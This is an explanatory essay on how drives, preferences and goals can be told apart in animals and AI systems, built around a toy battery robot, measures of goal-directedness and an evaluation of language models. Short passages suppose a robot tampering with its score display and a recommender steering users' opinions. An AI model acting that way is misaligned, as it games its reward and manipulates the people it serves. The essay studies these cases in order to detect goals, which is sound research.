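Evolutionary accounts usually don't treat drives as the most advanced form of motivation, though listing them after rules and optimisers could suggest that they are. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that drives came before preferences, meaning representations of goals in the outside world that an animal can use to work out what to do. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) sets out and criticises Sterelny's reasoning.

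Sterelny begins with beliefs. A cockroach can rely on one cue, a puff of air, to know when to run. Other cues are less reliable. Fireflies find mates by their flashes, but some predators mimic these flashes to lure prey. Misleading or ambiguous surroundings favour animals that combine several cues and have several possible responses. A reed warbler, for instance, may judge a suspicious egg by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Sterelny thinks such abilities led to belief-like states, which track how things are without being tied to one response.

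Sterelny denies that the same argument explains preferences. All the parts of an animal benefit from its survival, so there is no advantage in its stomach sending false signals to its brain. Natural selection should therefore make signals of hunger and thirst clear, and a built-in order of priority can settle most conflicts between them. An animal that already has thirst would then seem not to need preferences about drinks. Sterelny accepts that preferences help when an animal has many possible actions or faces new kinds of need, but he is confident only that hominids have them.

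Spurrett replies that signals can be ambiguous even when nobody is cheating. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors for sugar. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for each warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so a brain has to combine many readings to judge temperature.

Even clear signals would not be enough, because they indicate what an animal needs but not how to get it. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has different drawbacks and risks. The robot with two drives had exact readings of its charge and backlog, yet it still drained its battery when deliveries doubled.

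Spurrett also thinks Sterelny's requirements for preferences are too demanding. For Spurrett, the core of desire is motivational strength. When an agent can't do two things at once, it does the one it wants more. To do this, it must rank its actions by their likely results, which it may be able to do without reasoning about means and ends.

Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, goes further and argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, though he doesn't claim that they did. His main evidence is model-free reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Programs that use these methods learn to rank the actions available in each state, but they contain no model of how one state leads to another. He adds that most animals use the same limbs for several purposes. A dog can't walk and scratch at the same time, so its nervous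 system needs some way to choose between them, and a ranking by value would help even if the dog stored no representation of the world. Spurrett warns that researchers often simplify the task for model-free programs, for example by telling a chess program where every piece is.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "preference". The Q-learner has preferences in Spurrett's sense but not in Sterelny's. But Spurrett and Sterelny also disagree about facts, such as how reliably a body signals its needs.

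Papineau doubts that any sharp line separates drives from preferences. Sterelny says that preferences can be about the outside world, but Papineau thinks drives can be too. He takes the target of the male sex drive to be fertilisation, whatever hormone turns the drive on and off. Sterelny also says that preferences let an animal acquire new wants, but many birds and mammals come to value a landmark they pass on the way to food. Finally, Sterelny says that preferences free an animal from immediate feelings of reward. Papineau answers with a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost his emotional reactions and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without making it.

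Sterelny's remaining criterion for preferences is that they let several motives shape one action, as when a hungry sparrow calls others to join it at a risky feeding site. Papineau would expect this of any animal whose motives don't demand incompatible actions. Tyrrell's simulation supports Papineau, since the most successful mechanism let every drive influence each choice. Papineau concludes that humans have a wider range of wants mainly because they can represent more things, not because they have a special kind of motivation.

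The word "drive" also causes confusion. Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, contrasts drive-based organisms, which react by behavioural reflexes, with desire-based organisms, which consult explicit representations of what they ought to do. A drive-based organism in this sense follows stimulus-response rules and need not regulate anything. The "rule following" in Schulz's title refers to desire-based organisms, which can apply a general rule instead of memorising what to do in each situation.

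Schulz thinks Sterelny never made the relative benefits of the two arrangements clear, and proposes that desires save memory. If the robot had to deal with 3 levels of charge, 10 sizes of backlog and 10 kinds of charger, a table of reflexes would need 300 entries. The robot could instead consult one instruction, to take the action that leaves the smallest total drive, as long as it could predict what each action would do. But it would have to calculate at every step, so the saving might not be worthwhile, and Schulz says only that desires can be adaptive. A robot that used this instruction would be desire-based in Schulz's sense, even though it only regulated its drives.

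### What an agent's preferences are about

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger avoid the question of order by sorting agents by what they value. They draw a boundary between an agent and its environment and distinguish four things the agent could assign utility to. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible values states of the environment. One that wants only inner peace values its own internal states. One that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality values its observations, and one that just wants to twitch values its actions. An agent can also value a combination of these, like a person who wants to improve the world but refuses to do certain things to achieve it. Agents of any of these kinds can be short-sighted or far-sighted.

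The robot that gets a point each time it performs WORK values an action, so it would keep working at an empty bench. If it got points for finished parts, it would value a state of the environment. If it valued the number on its score display, it would value an observation, so it might tamper with the display.

Drive-based robots divide in the same way. Suppose a robot could jam its battery gauge at 3 units. It would have a reason to do so if it regulates the gauge's reading, but not if it regulates the charge itself. Both kinds of robot have an internal standard. However, Xu and Hubinger's "internal states" are closer to memories, which the agent forms from its observations, so a battery might count as part of the environment in their classification.

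Xu and Hubinger assume that every agent maximises an explicit utility function, so their scheme has no natural place for the robot with the red light. It also does not distinguish a battery with a set point from a score that can rise without limit, if both are states of the environment.

### Which features vary independently

How far ahead a robot looks can vary independently of what it is trying to achieve. The table compares robots that get a point for each WORK with robots that regulate their charge and backlog. Some consider only the next step, while others consider an indefinite future with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

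| Robot | 1 unit left, two parts waiting and two more arriving at each step | Full battery, no parts waiting or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Points, next step only | WORK | WORK |
| Points, γ = 0.9 | CHARGE | WORK |
| Two drives, next step only | WORK | CHARGE |
| Two drives, γ = 0.9 | CHARGE | CHARGE |

In these cases, the robot's horizon determines whether it saves its last unit of charge, and its standard of success determines whether it rests when it has nothing to do. An engineer could store any row of the table as a pair of rules, so neither choice shows whether the robot compares outcomes when it acts.

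Some of the features depend on others. A robot that never compares outcomes can't give more or less weight to distant ones, so the ability to compare has to come before a long horizon. This part of the ranking applies to machines as well as animals, but the standard of success has no fixed place in the order. Animals may have had drives long before they could plan, but a chess engine plans many moves ahead without regulating anything, and an engineer can give a planner drives from the start.

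A drive-based agent that plans doesn't need a type of its own, because it only combines a long horizon with an internal standard. Agents that choose in different ways at different times are harder to place. Xu and Hubinger give the example of weakness of will, in which a person pursues the best outcome in some states of mind and acts from habit in others.

Suppose the points-earning robot with γ = 0.9 also has a safety reflex that makes it charge whenever its red light is on. Without the reflex, it would accept a one-step offer of 8 points to stop permanently, whatever its charge. With the reflex, it still accepts at 2 or 3 units of charge, but at 1 unit, when its future is worth least, the reflex sends it to the charger and the offer lapses. An observer who assumed that one mechanism made every choice would conclude that the robot valued its future most when its battery was nearly empty.

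## Tests for whether a system has a goal

The observer who misread the robot with the safety reflex assumed it had a goal and never checked whether a different mechanism could explain its behaviour. Researchers have proposed several ways to check this. Some compare how well different descriptions predict a system's behaviour, while others change the effects of its actions and see whether it then behaves differently.

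### The intentional stance

Under Daniel Dennett's test, people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. An observer can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from what its designer built it to do, or by treating it as rational, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. An observer taking this stance works out what the system ought to believe, given what it can sense, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. *Agents and Devices* discusses his example of a falling stone. Newtonian physics predicts the stone's motion better than the intentional stance does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

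Of the example robots, the episodic optimiser is the one for which describing a robot by what it wants saves the most space. A table of its choices over 12 steps has 36 entries, but an observer can predict all of them except the ties from "it wants as many points as possible by step 12", using backward induction. A score and a value of γ likewise give a short description of the discounted optimiser, as do two wants of varying strength for the drive-based controller.

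For the rule-based robot, the test's result depends on what the observer knows. An observer who has never noticed the red light can predict the robot's behaviour well by assuming that it wants to keep earning. One who knows about the light can make the same predictions with no more effort, and will also be right when the charger isn't working.

A purely reactive system passes Dennett's test if its rules are complicated enough, as AlphaGo's policy network does, so the test can't identify the mechanism behind a system's behaviour. Dennett need not count this as a failure, because he thinks attributing a goal to a system is justified by how useful it is for prediction.

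### Weighing an agent against a device

*Agents and Devices* turns the comparison into a calculation. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for it. An observer who starts out undecided calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of explanation, averaged over all the devices and all the goals under consideration:

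P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

The paper applies this to a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while a device chooses each direction from its last move and whatever is in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 250 million to 1 in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was too hard for any simple device to reach.

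One path led towards one balloon and then turned towards another. A device seemed the more likely source of this path until the researchers allowed for agents that change goals. An agent then became overwhelmingly more likely.

The same formulas work for the robot. Suppose an observer watches it repeat WORK, WORK, CHARGE four times. Under the device explanation, each level of charge has its own unknown probability of producing WORK. If all values of that probability are equally likely beforehand, four identical choices at one level have a probability of 1/5, and the whole log has a probability of 1/125. The agent explanation has one unknown error rate, and 12 choices without an error have a probability of 1/13. If the observer is considering four goals and only one fits well, this falls to roughly 1/52. The odds are then more than 2 to 1 in favour of an agent.

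These odds are the same whether the log came from the red-light rule, the discounted optimiser or the controller with a double-weighted backlog. They also depend heavily on the observer's choices. If the observer considers 20 goals instead of four, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of a device. If the device explanation refers to the red light instead of the level of charge, it has only two unknown probabilities and gives the log a probability of 1/45, slightly higher than under the agent explanation with four goals.

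More data doesn't correct the observer's mistake. After 120 steps of the same cycle, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of an agent, although the red light explains everything the rule-based robot does. The formula penalises the device explanation for two unknown probabilities and the agent explanation for only one.

The episodic optimiser's log departs from the cycle only once in 12 steps, when it works instead of charging on the last step. That one action raises the odds that the system is an agent to about 10 to 1, because a device that responds to charge alone would take it only through noise.

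*Discovering Agents* raises two objections to this approach. If a system has very few possible behaviours, its description is already short, and referring to a goal can't shorten it. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it can attribute a goal to an object whose effect is accidental, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe and is therefore optimal for reducing the flow of water.

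### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* uses a causal test for whether a system has a goal. The experimenter changes how the system's actions affect the world, gives the system a chance to find out, and checks whether its policy changes. By this test, a rock blocking a pipe does not have the goal of blocking it, because the rock stays the same size when the pipe gets wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so 75 percent of the time the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, going right works only 30 percent of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese and has learned about the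 ice will then go left.

An engineer could swap the robot's controls so that the WORK command charges the battery and the CHARGE command does a unit of work. Both optimisers swap their commands once they have this information, and so does a drive-based controller that predicts the results of its actions. A Q-learner that is still learning makes the same change by trial and error. The rule-based robot continues to issue WORK, which now keeps its battery full, so its red light never comes on and it never earns another point.

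A further step separates means from ends more directly than any of the prediction-based tests. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is standing, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. For the robot, the experimenters could connect a mains cable that lets it work with an empty battery, and then break and repair the charger. The points-earning optimisers have no reason to respond, because their charge no longer affects their points. The drive-based controller still charges when the charger works and gives up when it doesn't, because it regulates the charge itself.

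Adaptation can also reveal what a system has learned about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a hypothetical doctor who changes treatment policy when a disease disappears from the population. Someone who can't observe the diseases could still work out how they are causally related by watching the doctor adapt. In simulations, this method usually recovered the right causal structure, even from agents that adapted fairly badly.

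The causal test can detect influence that designers meant to prevent. Suppose a recommender aims for the clicks that a model of its user predicts, rather than real clicks, so that it has nothing to gain by changing the user's opinions. If engineers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, which would change the recommender's policy. By this test, the recommender would be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

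The test requires separating the facts that stay fixed while a system acts from the events that depend on them. In a comment on a summary of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey doubted that this separation has an objective answer and asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repeated interactions suggest a natural division, in which the fixed facts are those that stay the same from round to round, so that a system could learn them. He traced the reflex's purpose to evolution, an answer that belongs with theories about how a system was made.

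### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which is closer to Dennett's idea. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a given score than by guessing at random.

The observer doesn't have to assume that the system is competent. A number β represents how reliably it picks the action with the higher score. If Q(a) is the expected score of action a, the predicted probability of that action is

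p(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / the sum of exp(βQ(a′)) over all available actions a′

When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Among all policies that achieve a given average score, this one is the most random, so it adds no further assumptions about the system. That is where the name "maximum entropy" comes from, entropy being a measure of randomness. If n actions are available at each choice, the measure is

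MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)], added up over all the system's choices

The average is over the actions the system takes. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese, goes towards it 80 percent of the time, and scores +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best value of β is ln 2, which predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the prediction is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, and one that moves at random gets 0.

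Now suppose the robot has 1 unit of charge and one step left, and the score is the points it earns. The episodic optimiser works, which is the best action, so its goal-directedness is 0.69. The rule-based robot charges, which is the worst action, but it also gets 0.69 because the observer can predict it perfectly with a negative β, as though it were trying to avoid points. MacDermott and colleagues note this and treat reliable failure as no more accidental than reliable success, but they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two. If the score is instead the charge left at the end, the rule-based robot takes the best action and the episodic optimiser takes the worst. Both results are correct, so a goal-directedness value means little unless the score is also given.

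When the score an agent is pursuing is unknown, a program can search for the score that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, measured goal-directedness towards the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well became weaker evidence that the agent was trying to do well. When the program chose the score, the measure stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

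The search has to exclude scores based on the actions themselves, because otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum simply for doing what it does. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. They also prove that if an agent's actions affect next week's results only through tomorrow's results, the agent will appear at least as directed towards tomorrow's results as towards next week's. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, but harder to distinguish from the short-term goals that serve them.

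The measure also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first choice leads them to different parts of the environment. In normal operation, the rule-based robot and the discounted optimiser get the same score. Swapping their controls would distinguish them, but MacDermott and colleagues left measuring systems under such interventions to later work.

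### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists distinguished goal-directed actions from habits in animals long before anyone proposed these measures. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes goal-directed actions as those an animal performs with the goal represented in memory, and habits as those it performs more automatically. A rat pressing a lever for food could be acting in either way.

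Experimenters use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal's behaviour is directed at a goal. They train the animal to press a lever for a particular food, then make that food unattractive by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When they offer the lever again, they deliver no food, because otherwise the animal could learn during the test that pressing now brings something it doesn't want. If it presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with the food's new value.

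In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed to earn one flavour of a nutritional drink. They drank that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other, so a general lack of appetite couldn't explain the difference.

Some experiments use two levers with different rewards. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* gives the usual index, in which each term is a number of presses:

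(valued lever − devalued lever) / (valued lever + devalued lever)

A rat that presses 30 times for the food it still wants and 10 times for the food it no longer wants scores 0.5, while one that ignores the change scores about 0.

For this test, suppose the robot has two workbenches, left and right, that each earn 1 point, and that it has used both equally. The operator then announces that the left bench now earns nothing, and hides the score during the test. In another version, which copies the free meal, the operator clears the left bench's backlog by hand.

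| Robot | Left bench earns nothing, score hidden | Score visible again | Left backlog cleared by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light rule | Uses both benches | Uses both benches | Uses both benches |
| Q-learner without a world model | Uses both benches | Leaves the left bench after an unrewarded attempt | Uses both benches |
| Planner, episodic or discounted | Leaves the left bench at once | Stays at the right bench | Uses both benches |
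| Drive-based controller | Uses both benches | Uses both benches | Leaves the left bench at once |

The planner stores each bench's result separately from that result's worth, so it can change the worth and recalculate. The Q-learner stores only one number for each action. At γ = 0.9, working with a full battery has a value of about 7.01 at either bench, and the announcement doesn't change that. If the learner completely replaces its old estimate after each step, one unrewarded attempt reduces the left bench's value to 6.01, and the learner switches to the right bench.

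Rats can show the same delayed reaction. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing for a food that experimenters had paired with illness, even though their fewer visits to the food tray showed that it had lost its appeal. When pressing delivered the food again, the rats in the saline group whose food had been paired with illness pressed less. Their counterparts in a group given the drug eticlopride kept pressing about as much as rats whose food had kept its value. The saline group's behaviour resembles the Q-learner's and the eticlopride group's resembles the rule's, though a slowly changing habit would also fit the eticlopride result.

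For the drive-based controller, the experimenter has to devalue something the controller regulates. Tests that use a free meal are therefore ambiguous. A full animal might press less because it has worked out that the food is no longer worth having, or because a drive that triggers pressing has weakened. Pairing the food with illness avoids this problem because the animal is still hungry.

Failing a devaluation test doesn't always indicate a well-practised habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 31, as the standard account predicts. But rats also failed to respond after two or eight sessions. The rats with this little training did not clearly distinguish the lever they had trained on from an unfamiliar one, so they may not yet have learned what the lever was for.

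Distinguishing an episodic planner from a discounted one requires a test of their planning horizons, such as observing how they act at the end of an episode or offering them points to stop permanently. Devaluation can't distinguish them.

### Do language models use what they can do?

A system might perform badly because it is incapable or because it isn't pursuing the task very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

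(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

A value of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, however poor they are, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The rule-based robot's score depends on what counts as its "capabilities". Over 12 steps, the robot earns 8 points, the best possible total is 9, and random choices earn about 4.4 on average. Its goal-directedness is therefore 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78. But the robot can't count steps, and no fixed rule based on its three levels of charge earns more than 8. Measured against the best such rule, it scores 1 even though it never compares outcomes, so this measure doesn't distinguish a good rule from an optimiser.

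Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models worked in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 percent of the block's height.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which required careful measurement. In another, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. A third task also required it to build those towers while random errors changed a fifth of its actions and snippets of Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task combined all these demands. To estimate what each model could do, the researchers tested the component skills separately and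 simulated how well the model would do if it applied them fully to the whole task.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task, and longer transcripts did not explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them.

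Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order by how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

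The consistent ranking suggests that the study measured a real property of the models, at least in this one environment. It is less clear that this property is motivation. A model might fail to connect a skill it has just shown to the larger task, though Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. Developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model could be pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower, and the study measured only the goal in the prompt. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date.

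### Is there a fact to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. It adds that looking inside the system for its goal wouldn't solve this problem, because systems with different mechanisms can have the same goal.

A system can have a goal that it can't affect. In a grid without cheese, for example, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander about, so it behaves like a mouse with no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice 0. This doesn't mean that neither mouse wants cheese, but it is a sensible result for a measure of evidence, because behaviour that can't affect an outcome can't show whether the animal wants it.

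It is hard to tell how finely to describe a system's goal. Does a mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Experiments can answer some such questions, as Langosco and colleagues showed when they moved the coin in their platform game, but every experiment leaves finer distinctions open. To predict behaviour, we don't need to choose between two descriptions that give the same predictions in every situation the system could meet, but nobody can list all those situations in advance.

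Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival's plans may depend on that decision. Methods for solving such problems become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore suggest putting AI agents in realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence, without first assigning goals to the agents. They acknowledge that simulations will go out of date as people use agents in new ways. They don't object to measures of goal-directedness as practical tools with clearly stated assumptions.

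*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. It argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make beforehand, and it calls the set of these choices a reference frame.

The rule-based robot fails the causal test on its own, but the combined system passes if the boundary also includes an engineer who rewrites the rule whenever the charger changes. The robot adapts by one standard, because it gives different commands at 1 and 2 units of charge, but not by another, because its response to each level stays the same. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing so.

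The causal test's inventors accept part of this. *Discovering Agents* states that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. One of its examples is a learning program with two components, a critic that estimates the value of actions and an actor that chooses actions using those estimates. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one. Zac Kenton, the lead author, wrote in the discussion of the forum summary that he expected the level of detail to affect how many agents a model contained, but not whether it contained any, though he had no results to support this.

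An answer that depends on a frame isn't arbitrary once people have agreed on the frame. A train's speed also depends on a frame, but two passengers who both measure it relative to the track will get the same number. This comparison gives the defenders of measurement only limited support, because physicists know exactly how to convert a speed between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined an agent's reference frame mathematically and that nobody knows which principles for choosing one are defensible. They suggest that Dennett's stance could supply such a principle, namely choosing the frame that predicts or explains best.

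Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, offers a way to narrow the choice. Ward says a system has agency to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful, and to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. He regards these as essentially the same condition. They seem to differ, however, because for years before the charger breaks, an observer can usefully describe the rule-based robot as wanting points. But requiring robust adaptation rules out many goals that fit only by luck, including the robot's apparent goal of getting points.

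People can also agree about a result without agreeing on what counts as an "agent". If a model includes the robot's two commands and their effects, anyone who swaps the controls will find that the informed optimisers swap their commands and the rule-based robot doesn't. An operator who wants to know whether a robot will keep earning after a rewiring needs that result, but doesn't have to decide whether the robot has a goal.

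## Whether a goal depends on how the system was made

Two robots can give the same results on all these tests even if an engineer programmed one and the other learned its program by trial and error. Some philosophers think this difference can determine whether a robot has a goal. Others think only the robot's present organisation matters.

### Dretske's conditions

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts, rather than merely behaves, when its thoughts govern what it does, and that learning must have given them this control. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that an output must meet to be an action on this theory:

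- Some of the system's internal states correlate with a feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in one of those states.
- It learns to do so partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, likes the taste, and a connection forms between the state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would rarely have brought food and the connection would not have formed. Dretske says the state has come to represent red pellets and amounts to a belief that they are there.

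The robot's red light correlates with low charge and causes the robot to recharge, but the robot fails the learning condition because an engineer made the connection. Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design could not establish such a connection as well as learning can. Butlin answers that if they could, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He concedes that the learning requirement needs more defence than this. In 1993 Dretske himself concluded from the requirement that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about networks that learn.

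### Why an image classifier has a function but no goal

Butlin objects that Dretske's theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, one pattern of activity in the network might come to correlate with pictures of pandas and to cause the output "panda". Training preserves the link between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlates with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. But Butlin thinks it pursues no goal and only performs a function, as a heart does.

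He traces the problem to the way such classifiers learn. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct answer for each input, and the system's output has no effect on the next input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what the system just did. To do well, the system has to learn how to reach situations where more reward is available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and adds it to Dretske's theory. On his account, a system is an agent only if learning helped shape how it responds to inputs, and that learning used information about how outputs lead to later inputs to improve results over a whole episode.

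According to a mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, the function of a part is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Butlin extends this theory to learning, which preserves the weights that have the right effects. But persisting because of an effect isn't always enough for a function. For example, a gas leak in a hose may last because the gas overcomes anyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. For a system to have a goal, the learning process must also store information about what follows from the system's outputs and use it to make reward more likely. We can then explain an output by what it contributes to later reward, and the goal belongs to the whole system rather than to one of its parts.

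### Learners, bandits and planners

On this account, a reinforcement learner can be an agent without representing where its actions lead. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then favours the actions with the highest averages. Suppose the robot starts each three-step episode with 1 unit of charge. It records 2 points for charging when it charges and then works twice, but only 1 point for working when it works immediately. It comes to favour charging without storing the fact that charging fills the battery. Butlin also counts systems as agents if they use Q-learning, which passes value back from state to state, or R-Max, which learns what each action does and then searches ahead.

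Some programs that engineers call reinforcement learners would not be agents by Butlin's condition. For example, a Q-learning robot with a discount factor of 0 learns only that WORK earns 1 point and CHARGE earns nothing. It would fail the condition because the effect of charging on its later options has no influence on what it learns.

Butlin says that programs that solve bandit problems are generally not agents either, because their choices don't change the situations they face. Li and colleagues' news recommender doesn't meet Butlin's condition, even though it could give up a more likely click now to improve its later choices. It improved them by making better estimates, not by changing which visitors arrived.

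Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners are harder to classify. Each learner's algorithm ignored later rewards, but population-based training favoured learners whose earlier choices had left them better off. The training process as a whole seems to meet Butlin's condition, but the individual algorithm does not, so whether such a learner is an agent depends on which process we say shaped it.

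Butlin also denies that a planner is an agent if a programmer supplied its model of the world, because it has learned nothing and has little autonomy. This excludes the robot that uses backward induction if an engineer programmed in the facts about its battery. On this view, a robot that learned the same facts by trying each action would be an agent, even if it stored them in the same form and ran the same calculation.

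This is one of Butlin's less convincing verdicts. The robot with the supplied model chooses each action for what that action makes possible later, and it works this out more explicitly than a Q-learner does. Butlin concludes that an agent's dispositions must arise from "learning or reasoning" that is sensitive to instrumental value, and the robot's reasoning has that sensitivity. The robot fails his test only because he separately requires learning.

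### Frozen networks and identical copies

Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough. Butlin still counts the frozen system as an agent, because its past learning explains what it does now. On this view, a system becomes an agent gradually during training, as learning explains more of its behaviour. Butlin sees some appeal in instead calling any system that can learn an agent, which would include untrained systems and exclude frozen ones. Kagan and colleagues' test would also exclude frozen systems, because it requires that a system's activity can change how it processes information.

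Suppose a Q-learner has settled on charging when it has 1 unit of charge and working when it has 2 or 3. An engineer writes down these three choices, uses supervised learning to train a second program to reproduce them, and then freezes both programs. Robots running the two programs do the same thing at every level of charge, and if the charger wears out, neither changes its behaviour. Butlin says that only the Q-learner is an agent. The effects of charging shaped the Q-learner directly, but they affected the copy only by determining which answers were in its training data.

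If the engineer lets both programs keep learning, they can come to behave differently. A worn charger changes the Q-learner's rewards, so the Q-learner may change its policy, while the copy changes only if someone gives it new answers. But an observer could predict this from the learning algorithms the programs now contain, without knowing how either acquired its policy. Once both are frozen, their different origins give the observer no reason to expect different behaviour.

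Ruoss and colleagues' chess network counts as an optimiser in this typology, but it would also fail Butlin's test because its training was supervised.

A further difficulty is that developers train a network once and then run many copies of the file. Butlin requires that the system itself has undergone the learning, and says that he means particular running systems, not algorithms. On a strict reading, the trained original would be an agent but its file copies would not. He could reply that a file copy inherits the original's history, much as an animal inherits traits that selection preserved in its ancestors. But a supervised copy, which is trained to reproduce the original's choices, also owes its behaviour to the original. He would therefore need to explain why copying the weights preserves the relevant history when copying the choices doesn't. One possible answer is that reward shaped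 the weights in the file, whereas training on correct answers shaped the weights in the supervised copy.

### Predictors of the next word

Butlin (2022) also denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent. During training, its predictions don't affect the text it receives next, so it has no opportunity to learn to choose words for their later effects. Choosing words this way could be useful when people use the model to write, because each word it produces then becomes part of its input. Some predictors seem to look ahead at possible continuations, but Butlin would not count this as agency if they did so only to predict the next word more accurately. A chatbot that could predict a user's replies would come closer. If it could also evaluate the conversations that might follow and choose its words accordingly, it would be taking instrumental actions.

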